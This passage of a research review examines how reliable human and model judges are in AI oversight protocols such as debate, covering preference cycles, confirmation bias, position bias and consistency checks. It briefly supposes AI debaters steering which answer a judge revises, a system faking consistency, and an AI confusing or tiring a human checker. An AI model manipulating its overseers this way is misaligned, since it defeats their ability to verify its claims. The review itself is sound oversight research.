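They found that votes between related models are more one-sided than the scores predict. For example, Llama 3 70B beat its smaller sibling, Llama 3 8B, in 64.7% of their 7,797 decisive contests. Their results against other models implied only 60.3%. The table shows how much larger the log-odds are between related models than the scores imply, with unrelated models as the baseline:

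| Relation between the models | 2023–24 votes | 2025 votes |
|---|---|---|
| Versions of one model | 1.37 times | 1.24 times |
| Sizes of one generation | 1.26 times | 1.15 times |
| Other models from one lab | 1.12 times | 1.17 times |

A factor of 1.37 turns a predicted 70% into 76%. The 2025 data contain far fewer votes, so those estimates are less certain.

As with gambles, similar options seem easier to compare, which violates strong stochastic transitivity but leaves the ranking intact. Correcting the scores for family relationships barely changed the leaderboard's order.

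The cause is less clear. Xing also found departures from a single scale in a smaller sample of 15,001 Arena votes. Sampling noise does not explain them, and Xing attributes them to uneven attention. Bakshi and colleagues object that limited attention should make near-copies harder to tell apart, but votes between near-copies are more decisive. They can't rule out a third explanation, that voters value different features and related models share those features.

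Under Luce's choice axiom, adding a third answer doesn't change the odds of people choosing one of the first two over the other. Votes on only two answers can't test this, but PRISM offers a limited test because 1,396 people rated between two and four answers on one screen. If a near-copy of answer A is added to A and B, it should take votes mainly from A, which would raise B's odds against A and violate the axiom. Bakshi and colleagues found clear evidence of this for only one pair of related models, Claude 2.0 and 2.1.

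### What raters respond to

A reward model learns whatever raters respond to, including features that have little to do with accuracy. *LFQA-HP-1M* (Jahan, Iqbal and Ray Choudhury, 2026) used nine measures of quality to predict which of two long answers people preferred. In a sample of 5,074 comparisons, coherence and completeness were the strongest predictors, while factual accuracy had only a moderate influence. About 70% of the sample came from Reddit and Stack Exchange, where votes on comments served as the preferences, so the result may not apply to people paid to rate AI answers.

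In 2023, Tom Hosking, Phil Blunsom and Max Bartolo varied how assertive AI answers sounded and found that annotators noticed fewer factual errors in the more assertive ones.

### Do human cycles justify cyclic models?

Some researchers want to replace the single score with a model that can represent cycles. The *general preference model* in *Beyond Bradley-Terry Models* (2024) gives each answer several numbers. In the simplest version, answer A has the numbers *a*₁ and *a*₂, B has *b*₁ and *b*₂, and the log-odds that A beats B are

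*a*₁*b*₂ − *a*₂*b*₁.

If the numbers are the coordinates of three points spaced evenly around a circle of radius 1, each answer beats the next 70% of the time, and the last beats the first.

Since a cycle has no best answer, *Nash learning* looks for a way of answering that wins at least half the time against any rival. If A beats B, B beats C and C beats A, each 60% of the time, the solution is to give each answer a third of the time, which wins 50% of contests against any of the three.

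The theoretical argument for these models rests on disagreement between people. *Statistical Impossibility and Possibility of Aligning LLMs with Human Preferences* (2025) proves that, without ties, scores can reproduce every majority verdict if and only if the majorities contain no cycle. It also shows that majority cycles arise under mild conditions even if every rater has a strict ranking. This result is the Condorcet paradox again, so it gives no reason to think that any individual's preferences are intransitive.

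There is little evidence that individual people's preferences form cycles. The cyclic test data in *Beyond Bradley-Terry Models* came from changing the criterion between comparisons. For example, A might beat B on honesty while B beats C on helpfulness. No rater expressed these cycles as overall preferences. *Improving LLM-as-a-Judge Inference with the Judgment Distribution* (2025) notes that no curated dataset of intransitive human preferences exists.

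Models that can represent cycles also barely improve predictions of real votes. When Bakshi and colleagues tested one on held-out Arena votes, it reduced prediction error by at most about 0.02%, and it did worse than Bradley–Terry scores on new pairs of AI models. However, Arena results average over many prompts and voters, which could hide cycles among the answers to a particular prompt.

Finding no cycles does not establish transitivity either. *A Likelihood-Ratio Test for Verifying Weak Stochastic Transitivity* (Toyoda, 2026) reverses the usual test and assumes a violation until the data rule it out. If three answers form a ranking in which every observed majority is 60%, the test needs about 105 votes on each pair to confirm weak stochastic transitivity at the 5% level, and about 420 if the majorities are 55%. Raters rarely judge the same AI answers even twice, and Toyoda tried the test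 only on simulated data.

Cyclic models may still be a sensible way to combine the votes of people who disagree. For a protocol that relies on one judge, the present evidence does not justify dropping the assumption that the judge's preferences form a ranking.

### Judges who have seen the AI's answer

A person who supervises an AI system often knows what the system claims before checking it. Recchia, Mangat and colleagues (2026), in *Confirmation Bias*, tested how this affects judgment. They recruited 106 UK freelancers, who each answered 48 two-choice questions about contract law, evidence law, surgery and Lojban, an invented language. Participants estimated the probability that each answer was correct before seeing GPT-4's answer, after reading it, and again after about 20 minutes of online research. They knew that GPT-4 was usually but not always right, and it answered 36 of the 48 questions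 correctly.

Half the participants also received research suggestions from GPT-4, which did not help. This group got 73% of the questions right and the others got 74%, a difference that was not significant. A participant who always accepted GPT-4's answer would have scored 75%. Experts judged that only 39% of the suggestions on questions GPT-4 got wrong were likely to lead a non-expert toward the right answer.

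On average, doing research made people more confident in GPT-4's answer even when it was wrong, though the increase was smaller than when it was right. Many participants treated a lack of contradictory evidence as confirmation. One wrote, "I had no choice but to lean towards the answer AI provided".

People can reasonably become more confident after a search that finds no problem, but this does not explain the average increase. Suppose someone starts with 75% confidence in GPT-4's answer, and research turns up a contradiction 40% of the time when the answer is wrong and 10% of the time when it is right. A careful judge's confidence should rise to 82% after finding no contradiction and fall to 43% after finding one. Averaged over the wrong answers, it should fall to 66%. An average increase suggests that people gave too much weight to research that seemed to support the answer, although the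 study included only 12 wrong answers.

Chatting with the model didn't help in an earlier experiment either. Recchia and colleagues had 192 people answer questions after chatting with GPT-3.5, which was right 75% of the time on its own. The people were right 69% of the time, or 73% if they also saw a short argument for each side.

These results cast doubt on a 2022 experiment by Samuel Bowman and colleagues, in which people working with a model scored higher than either the model alone or people alone. Recchia and colleagues reanalysed the transcripts and found that, on factual questions, participants who answered correctly had exchanged fewer messages with the model, and accuracy was highest among those who sent none. Participants may have answered from their own knowledge when they could and otherwise trusted the model. This strategy improves accuracy, but people who use it can't catch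 the model's mistakes on questions they know nothing about. Different judges also repeat the same mistakes, so their answers are not independent.

### People and models as judges of debates

Debate helped people in the experiments by Carro and colleagues, which had 507 participants in all and used copies of Claude Opus 4.5 as debaters. Accuracy rose from 41.3% to 57.6% after people judged a debate alone. The increase is stronger evidence than the final accuracy, because the percentages imply 92 judges, and 92 people flipping coins would reach at least 57.6% about 9% of the time.

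Another group, who read debates before discussing them, improved from 52.0% to 63.0%, but the increase was not significant after correction for multiple tests. Debate seems to correct some false beliefs, but the experiments don't show that it makes individual judges reliable.

In another condition, people read a debate about one claim and then answered a question about a related claim. For example, after a debate about US policy on supersonic aircraft in the 1970s, they might be asked whether an accident in 2000 involved a commercial flight. They were right 58.4% of the time, up from 50.6% before the debate. The 95% confidence interval for the later figure runs from 49% to 67%, so it is unclear whether the correction extended to related questions.

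Language models responded to the same debates in different ways. GPT-5.2's accuracy rose from 84.9% to 90.4%, while the accuracy of Gemma 3 4B, a small open model, fell from 72.3% to 47.5%. Carro and colleagues also instructed models to hold a true or false general belief about each topic. Claude Sonnet 4 then moved further toward its assigned belief. Its accuracy fell from 13.1% to 8.1% with false beliefs and rose from 91.4% to 93.4% with true ones. Gemini 2.5 Pro corrected some false beliefs, and its accuracy rose from 3.5% to 20.2%. These conditions may imitate a mistaken person poorly, because being told to hold a belief differs from believing it.

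### Language models in place of human judges

Developers often use language models to judge answers because human judgments are expensive, but this adds a strong position effect. *PRIMEAPE* (2026) tested model judges in several languages, showing them each pair of answers in both orders. The judges chose the first answer both times in 15.0% of comparisons and the second both times in 4.2%, so position rather than content decided almost a fifth of the verdicts.

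The effect varies widely in size. *A Shared Taste for Model-Written Text* (2026) examined 27 sets of choices by older models, and position decided between 8% and 84% of the choices in each set, with a median of 40%. Newer models can have the problem too. In *Distill, Debate, Discover*, Claude Opus 4.8 gave the same verdict in both orders only 72% to 76% of the time when judging the significance and clarity of research ideas.

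Model judges can also exaggerate human biases. In *PRIMEAPE*, when one answer was at least twice as long as the other, they favoured the longer one 9.1 percentage points more often than human annotators did. The difference nearly disappeared when the lengths were similar. Most of the judges also favoured text from related models by 5 to 11 points. *A Shared Taste for Model-Written Text* detected no such preference in its data, so the preference may depend on the models and tasks.

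Model judges also produce cycles. Jahan and colleagues found cycle rates of 4.7% for GPT-4o, 12.2% for Llama 4 and 15.3% for Gemini 2.5 when comparing long answers. Independent errors on about 5%, 14% and 19% of comparisons would explain these rates even if each judge had a fixed ranking. *Investigating Non-Transitivity in LLM-as-a-Judge* (2025) found cyclic patterns among models of similar strength and among models far apart in strength.

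Cycles may also come from a mixture of rankings, as in some models of human choice. *Multiple latent orderings better predict language model preferences* (2026) tested language models on facts, jokes and moral dilemmas and found that several rankings predicted their choices better than one. Model judges that reasoned in writing before comparing two answers were more accurate but also more often intransitive, according to *Improving LLM-as-a-Judge Inference with the Judgment Distribution*.

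Context independence also fails, at least on average. Bakshi and colleagues collected 138,400 judgments from four model judges. Adding a near-copy of answer A to a choice between A and B raised B's odds against A by about 10%, compared with adding an unrelated answer of similar strength. Much of this may come from differences between prompts, because the average effect within single prompts was about 3% and not clearly different from zero.

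Even an accurate model judge may be a poor substitute for a pool of people. In *Distill, Debate, Discover*, two model judges agreed on 82% of comparisons, while two people agreed on only 44%. Doubly-efficient debate requires the share of people who would give each answer, and model judges that agree this often would not reproduce it.

### The missing perturbation experiments

UK AISI has called for experiments with human subjects to test whether small changes to the inputs of an oversight protocol can produce very different verdicts, which may be impossible to rule out by proof. It says it knows of no earlier work on this question.

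No published experiment appears to have tested this directly. Carro and colleagues swapped the order of the debaters' arguments to cancel position effects, not to measure them. They also changed the question, but by too much to count as a small perturbation. Ghafouri and colleagues studied small changes in wording, but only in ratings of single prompts and answers.

A direct test could give different groups of judges the same debate with the final question reworded, the debaters' order reversed, or one true statement replaced by another. If about 60% of verdicts are correct, the test would need about 1,500 judges per version to have an 80% chance of detecting a change of five percentage points. With 92 judges per version, as in the debate condition of Carro and colleagues, it could reliably detect only changes of about 20 points or more.

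## Can pooling, reflection or consistency checks repair the violations?

Pooling many people's judgments removes random error and rarely produces a majority cycle in practice, but it keeps any mistake they share. People who reconsider their choices can become more consistent without becoming more accurate. Consistency checks help identify better forecasters, but a forecaster can be perfectly consistent and badly wrong. Designers can also build a protocol that tolerates a limited amount of error instead of trying to repair human judgment.

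### Ranking essays by comparing pairs

Some teachers and examiners mark essays by *comparative judgment*. Assessors see two essays at a time and say which is better. The Bradley–Terry model, fitted to their answers, then gives each essay a score on a single scale, without the assessors having to agree on what a mark of 14 out of 20 means.

The *reliability* of the scores is the share of their variance that comes from real differences between the essays, as the pool of assessors sees them, rather than random error. Data from 49 assessments suggested that each essay needs 10 to 14 comparisons for a reliability of 0.7, and 26 to 37 for 0.9. In *Comparative judgement as a research tool*, Kinnear, Jones and Davies (2025) analysed 101 data sets from a range of disciplines and concluded that ten comparisons per item are generally enough, but they recommended requiring a reliability of 0.8 instead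 of the customary 0.7.

Comparing each of 100 essays ten times takes 500 judgments, but even a judge who never errs can need 525 to rank them exactly. The scores therefore give only an approximate ranking. If quality and errors both follow a normal curve, about 85% of pairs are in the right order at a reliability of 0.8, and about 90% at 0.9. Most of the misplaced pairs are close in quality. Misplacing them matters little when marking essays, but a debater could deliberately choose such pairs.

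According to *On the bias and stability of the results of comparative judgment*, the usual estimate of reliability may also be too high when certain algorithms choose the pairs adaptively, or when judges apply different standards. Both conditions could easily arise if an AI system selected comparisons for a mixed pool of judges. High reliability also doesn't show that the judges reward the right things.

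### Majority cycles in elections

The Condorcet paradox, in which consistent voters produce cyclic majorities, would be common if people ranked options at random. With many voters, about 9% of elections with three options and about 25% of those with five would have no option that beats every other.

Real electorates almost never behave like this. *On the prevalence of Condorcet's paradox* (Barbaro and Kurella, 2025) used surveys taken after 253 elections in 59 countries, converting people's ratings of parties or candidates on an 11-point scale into rankings. A majority cycle left no overall winner only in Peru's 2011 presidential election, and that cycle disappeared when the respondents were weighted to correct for underrepresented groups. In 198 of the 212 parliamentary elections, none of 10,000 random resamples of the respondents produced such a cycle. Four elections had an overall winner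 but a cycle among the options below it.

Rankings made from ratings are always transitive. The study therefore shows that combining consistent people rarely creates cycles, not that people are consistent.

One likely reason is that voters compare parties on only a few shared dimensions, such as left to right. If everyone places the options on the same line and prefers those closer to their own position, the majorities can't form a cycle. Judges of research reports may weigh rigour, clarity and originality differently. With several dimensions, cycles can in theory run through the whole set of options, which would give considerable power to whoever controls the order of the votes. A debater might also pick reports in order to create a cycle. Nobody picks the parties in an election that way, so elections are weak evidence about this danger.

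### Mistakes that everyone shares

Bowkis and colleagues illustrate the problem of shared error with ten research papers, each offering evidence that a new AI system is not secretly pursuing its own goals. Suppose a reader starts with even odds that the system is safe, and each paper's reassuring result is twice as likely if it is safe as if it is not. If the papers are independent, they multiply the odds of safety by 2¹⁰ = 1,024, which leaves a risk of about 0.1%.

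Now suppose that all ten papers rely on the same theory of how AI systems behave, and that this theory has a 10% chance of being false. If it is false, the papers would look just as reassuring even if the system were unsafe. The overall risk is then about 9%, and more papers based on the same theory can't bring it below that.

This can happen even if none of the papers contains a mistake, because reviewers can have the same biases and AI researchers can be trained on the same data. Some connections are also hard to find, because a group of papers can be linked even if no two of them are correlated. Bowkis and colleagues consider having an AI system select a few key papers, which would leave fewer connections to understand. But people would then have to trust the system's judgment of which papers matter.

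According to Bowkis and colleagues, debate does not yet solve this problem. Debate breaks a claim into the steps of a deductive argument, but combining the ten papers requires estimating how their uncertainties depend on one another. A more varied pool of judges would help with errors that only some people make, but not with those that nearly everyone makes.

### Giving people a chance to reconsider

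If a judge's answers form a cycle, the simplest remedy is to point this out and ask again. Nielsen and Rehbeck tested how people respond to this in *When Choices Are Mistakes* (2022). They first asked 110 people, mostly students, which rules they wanted their choices to follow. Anyone who adopted transitivity agreed to have A chosen over C for them if they chose A over B and B over C.

About 85% of participants adopted each of six standard rules. Only about 10% adopted the opposite rules, such as choosing C over A in the same situation. The participants then chose between gambles, and those who had adopted a rule broke it about as often as those who had not. When a choice broke a rule that someone had adopted, the experimenters showed them the conflict. Participants could change their choices, drop the rule, do both or leave everything as it was. Some of the results were:

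| Rule | Violations | Changed choices to fit the rule | Dropped the rule | Changed nothing |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Transitivity | 41 | 66% | 5% | 17% |
| Independence of irrelevant alternatives | 63 | 78% | 2% | 19% |
| All six rules | 468 | 47% | 13% | 37% |

*Independence of irrelevant alternatives* means that someone who picks A from three options also picks A when one of the others is removed. Decoy options can make people break this rule. In a related study, Benjamin, Fontana and Kimball (*Reconsidering Risk Aversion*, 2020) asked 596 students to reconsider inconsistent choices about hypothetical retirement investments. The revised choices were more consistent with almost all the rules tested.

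Later work makes the effect look smaller and less general. Bayle, Dubois and Varaine (2026), in *Reconsidering mistakes*, reanalysed Nielsen and Rehbeck's data one rule at a time. They found that people were clearly more willing to revise their choices to fit the standard rule than to fit its opposite for only two rules, transitivity and independence of irrelevant alternatives.

Bayle and colleagues then ran a new online experiment on independence of irrelevant alternatives with 451 people. Participants who adopted the rule and then broke it revised an average of 21% of their violations to fit it, compared with 7% for the opposite rule. In the original experiment, the average for the standard rule was 71%. However, 51% of the online participants had adopted the opposite rule, so many may not have understood the rules or paid much attention.

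Herweg, Hippel and colleagues (2026), in *Axiom Preferences and Choice Mistakes under Risk*, suspected that the absurd opposite rules had made the standard ones look more attractive. They left out the opposites and let 237 participants review all their relevant choices, not just the inconsistent ones. They also used gambles in which people might break a rule to avoid regret.

About 70% of the violations with a clear interpretation were intentional, meaning that people kept breaking the rule and ended up rejecting it. The other 30% were mistakes, where people endorsed the rule and revised their choices to fit it. Intentional violations of transitivity also outnumbered mistaken ones. A verifier can therefore ask a judge to reconsider a cycle, but can't assume that the judge will consider it a mistake.

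### Does revision improve accuracy?

These experiments can't show whether people's revised choices are more accurate, because choices between gambles have no answer key. With research reports, removing a cycle can make a judge less accurate. Suppose the correct order is A, B, C. The judge prefers A to B and B to C, but mistakenly prefers C to A. Reversing any one of the three answers removes the cycle:

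| Answer reversed | Resulting order | Pairs in the wrong order |
|---|---|---|
| C over A | A, B, C | 0 |
| A over B | B, C, A | 2 |
| B over C | C, A, B | 2 |

A judge who starts with one error and reverses a randomly chosen answer ends up with 1.33 errors on average. Revision improves accuracy only if the judge finds the mistake more than half the time.

A debater who points out the cycle can also influence which answer the judge changes. Alice might present the answer that hurts her case as the obvious mistake. A safer protocol would have the verifier ask all three questions again without saying which answer looks wrong. Repetition would correct a lapse of attention, but a judge who sincerely prefers C to A would produce the same cycle again.

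### Does consistency indicate accuracy?

Forecasting gives better evidence because events eventually show who was right. Suppose a forecaster gives a candidate a 70% chance of winning and a 50% chance of not winning. The closest pair of probabilities that add up to 100% is 60% and 40%. A common measure of accuracy adds up the squared errors:

| | Candidate wins | Candidate doesn't win |
|---|---|---|
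| Original forecasts, 70% and 50% | 0.3² + 0.5² = 0.34 | 0.7² + 0.5² = 0.74 |
| Adjusted forecasts, 60% and 40% | 0.4² + 0.4² = 0.32 | 0.6² + 0.6² = 0.72 |

The adjustment reduces the error whether or not the candidate wins, but not by much. Another forecaster might give the candidate a 10% chance of winning and a 90% chance of not winning. These forecasts are consistent, but if the candidate wins, their squared errors add up to 1.62, almost five times the inconsistent forecaster's total.

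Researchers also use consistency to weight forecasters. In *coherence weighting*, forecasters answer several related questions, and those whose probabilities are more consistent with one another get more weight in the average. *Probabilistic Coherence Weighting for Optimizing Expert Forecasts*, a 2013 paper by Christopher Karvetski and colleagues, develops this method.

*Aggregating Large Sets of Probabilistic Forecasts by Weighted Coherent Adjustment* tested this idea on nearly half a million probability estimates about the 2008 US presidential election, from about 16,000 people. Making the estimates consistent produced significantly more accurate forecasts when people who seemed more credible got more weight than when everyone got equal weight.

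In 2018, Mandel, Karvetski and Dhami reported that adjusting each intelligence analyst's probabilities to be consistent, then averaging them across analysts, reduced the average error by 61%. The averaging contributed to this gain, so the 61% does not measure the effect of consistency alone.

Collins, Mandel and Karvetski (2023) distinguish two reasons why consistency can go with accuracy. Measures of accuracy themselves reward forecasts that follow the rules of probability, as in the 70% and 50% example, and consistency can also be a sign of knowledge. They also find that coherence weighting sometimes reduces accuracy, especially in its most biased forms. Giving a few people most of the weight may make averaging less effective. If 100 forecasters are equally good and their errors are independent, keeping only ten of them makes the average's standard error about three times as large.

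Daniel Paleka and colleagues applied the same idea to AI forecasters in 2024. If a model gives both major US parties a 60% chance of winning the presidency, a trader could guarantee a profit by betting against both at those odds. Paleka's team used the size of such profits to measure inconsistency, and found that more consistent models tended to make more accurate forecasts. A developer can measure consistency before anyone knows the outcomes.

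The connection may weaken if a system gains something by looking consistent. It could choose one probability and calculate all the others from it, without knowing anything more about the subject. In prover-estimator debate, Bob's probabilities can also be consistent while his conclusion is wrong.

One inconsistent set of answers from a person is also weak evidence of ignorance, because individual estimates are so noisy. A verifier would need many sets of related questions to tell good judges from bad ones.

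### Allowing a debater to overrule the judge

In 2025, Geoffrey Irving of UK AISI proposed a form of debate that tolerates some systematic error. It assumes that human answers are wrong on at most a fraction ε of questions, but nothing about which ones. Alice argues that a claim is true, and Bob tries to refute it. Bob chooses a rule that marks at most a fraction ε of all questions as unreliable. Whenever a marked question reaches the judge, Bob can replace the answer with any other.

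With unlimited computing power on both sides, Alice can win if and only if she has an argument that survives Bob overruling up to a fraction ε of the judge's answers. Suppose her claim requires support from a majority of 99 studies, and the judge is asked only whether each study supports it and would say yes for 66. With ε = 10%, Bob can overrule nine answers, which leaves 57 in favour, so Alice still wins. With ε = 20%, he can overrule 19, which leaves 47, so she loses. The proposal applies the idea of a robust computation to the judge's mistakes.

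Bob's rule may be too long to write down. Irving therefore suggests saving a copy of Bob, called Cliff, and asking Cliff whether to reject each question. The verifier resets Cliff to the saved state each time so he can't adapt to earlier questions. It also tests Cliff on a random sample of questions to make sure he doesn't reject too many. A remaining difficulty is that Cliff has to plan his rejections before the debate starts.

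The fraction ε has no meaning until someone specifies which questions it refers to. It could refer to the questions people normally answer or to the questions trained debaters put to the judge, and these can be very different. Suppose people answer a million ordinary questions and ε is 1%, so they could be wrong about 10,000. If skilled debaters always end up at the same 500 strange questions, the judge could be wrong about all 500 without violating the assumption. Bob could also mark all 500, and then even an honest Alice could lose every debate.

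Developers can observe which questions trained debaters ask the judge, so they can define ε using those questions instead. But they would still need evidence that people answer nearly all of them correctly. Further training could change the questions, and developers would then have to collect this evidence again.

The researcher Wei Dai objected that nobody can measure ε for questions without known answers. Irving replied that more expensive judgments, such as those from a team with more expertise and time, can sometimes serve as a standard. If such a team rechecked 300 randomly chosen answers and found no mistakes, developers could be 95% confident that the error rate was below about 1%. However, this check would miss any mistakes that the team also makes.

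Irving also suggested raising ε until debate no longer makes useful progress on a task, then lowering it a little. This finds the largest tolerance at which debate is still useful. It does not show that human error is within that tolerance, and Irving agreed that the option "isn't amazing".

Wei Dai also offered an analogy that suggests a deeper problem. In it, the judge is an oracle that knows whether any computer program will eventually stop, and the debate is about one particular program. Bob can overrule every answer related to that program, because those questions are a tiny fraction of all questions about programs. Alice can then win only if she can prove her claim without the oracle.

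The analogy assumes that Bob chooses his rule after seeing the claim, as he does in the version with Cliff. It is less worrying if ε is measured over the questions that come up in debates about that claim, since Bob could then overrule only a small share of the relevant answers. But developers would then need to know the judge's error rate for each kind of claim, which is harder to estimate than an overall average.

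### Accepting a claim only after enough checks

*Human–LLM Deliberation as Interactive Proof* (Zhang, Foster and Sedoc, 2026) describes a protocol in which a person questions a single AI system about a claim. Explanations can help the person decide what to look at next, but they never count as evidence. The person accepts the claim only after enough checks have passed, and rejects it as soon as one fails or time runs out.

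A check counts only if it has a known chance of exposing a false claim, whatever the AI system says. Zhang and colleagues use the example of a conference schedule that should have no conflicts. The organiser writes out every requirement in advance, such as no overlap between sessions with the same speaker. The organiser then picks requirements at random and checks the schedule against fixed records. If the schedule fails at least one of *J* requirements, each check has at least a 1/*J* chance of finding a conflict.

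People also make mistakes while checking. Let *q* be the largest chance that a false claim passes a correctly performed check, and let *c* be the smallest chance that the person performs the check correctly. A false claim then passes each check with probability at most

*q̄* = 1 − *c*(1 − *q*).

The evidence starts at 1, and each passed check multiplies it by 1/*q̄*. If the person accepts only when the evidence reaches 1/δ, the chance of ever accepting a false claim is at most δ. The chance of accepting a true claim is at least the product, over all the checks, of the chance that the AI system answers adequately and the person checks the answer correctly.

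Suppose a schedule has 100 requirements and the organiser performs 98% of checks correctly. Then *q* = 0.99 and *q̄* = 0.9902, so a schedule must pass 305 checks to keep the chance of accepting a bad one below 5%. Even if the AI system always answers well, a good schedule's guaranteed chance of passing them all is only 0.98³⁰⁵, or about 0.2%. Checking each of the 100 requirements once would be better, because a conflict would be missed at most 2% of the time and a good schedule would pass at least 13% of the time.

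The protocol works much better when each check is more likely to expose a false claim. In another example, an AI system claims to have multiplied two large matrices. A person can check the result without repeating the whole calculation by multiplying both the original matrices and the claimed result by a random list of numbers and seeing whether the answers match. This test exposes a wrong result at least half the time.

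With the error rates that Zhang and colleagues assume, five such tests accept a wrong result at most 3.3% of the time and a correct one at least 91% of the time. Repeating the whole calculation once takes the same total effort, but the limit on accepting a wrong result rises to 6.2% because the person is more likely to make a mistake in the full calculation. The advantage of the tests depends on how difficult each task is assumed to be. If the full calculation were only half as demanding, repeating it would meet the same targets.

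Zhang and colleagues tested a related procedure, but only with language models in both roles. Answers accepted without revision were more accurate for some tasks and pairs of models but not others. These simulations don't estimate how often people make mistakes.

The protocol limits how much an AI system can gain by steering the conversation. The person can follow up on suspicious details, as long as each round has a fixed chance of using a random check instead. If that chance is one half, each passed round provides about half as much evidence when the checks are weak, but the guarantee still holds.

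The protocol does not require judgments to be transitive or additive, or errors to be independent. But *c* must be a valid lower bound at every point in the conversation, even after an AI system has spent an hour trying to confuse or tire the person. This is a demanding form of context independence, though it may be realistic for a task as simple as comparing two times in a schedule. The claim must also be definitely true or false, and there must be checks with a known chance of exposing it if it is false. Nobody yet knows how to construct such checks for a claim that one research report is better than another.
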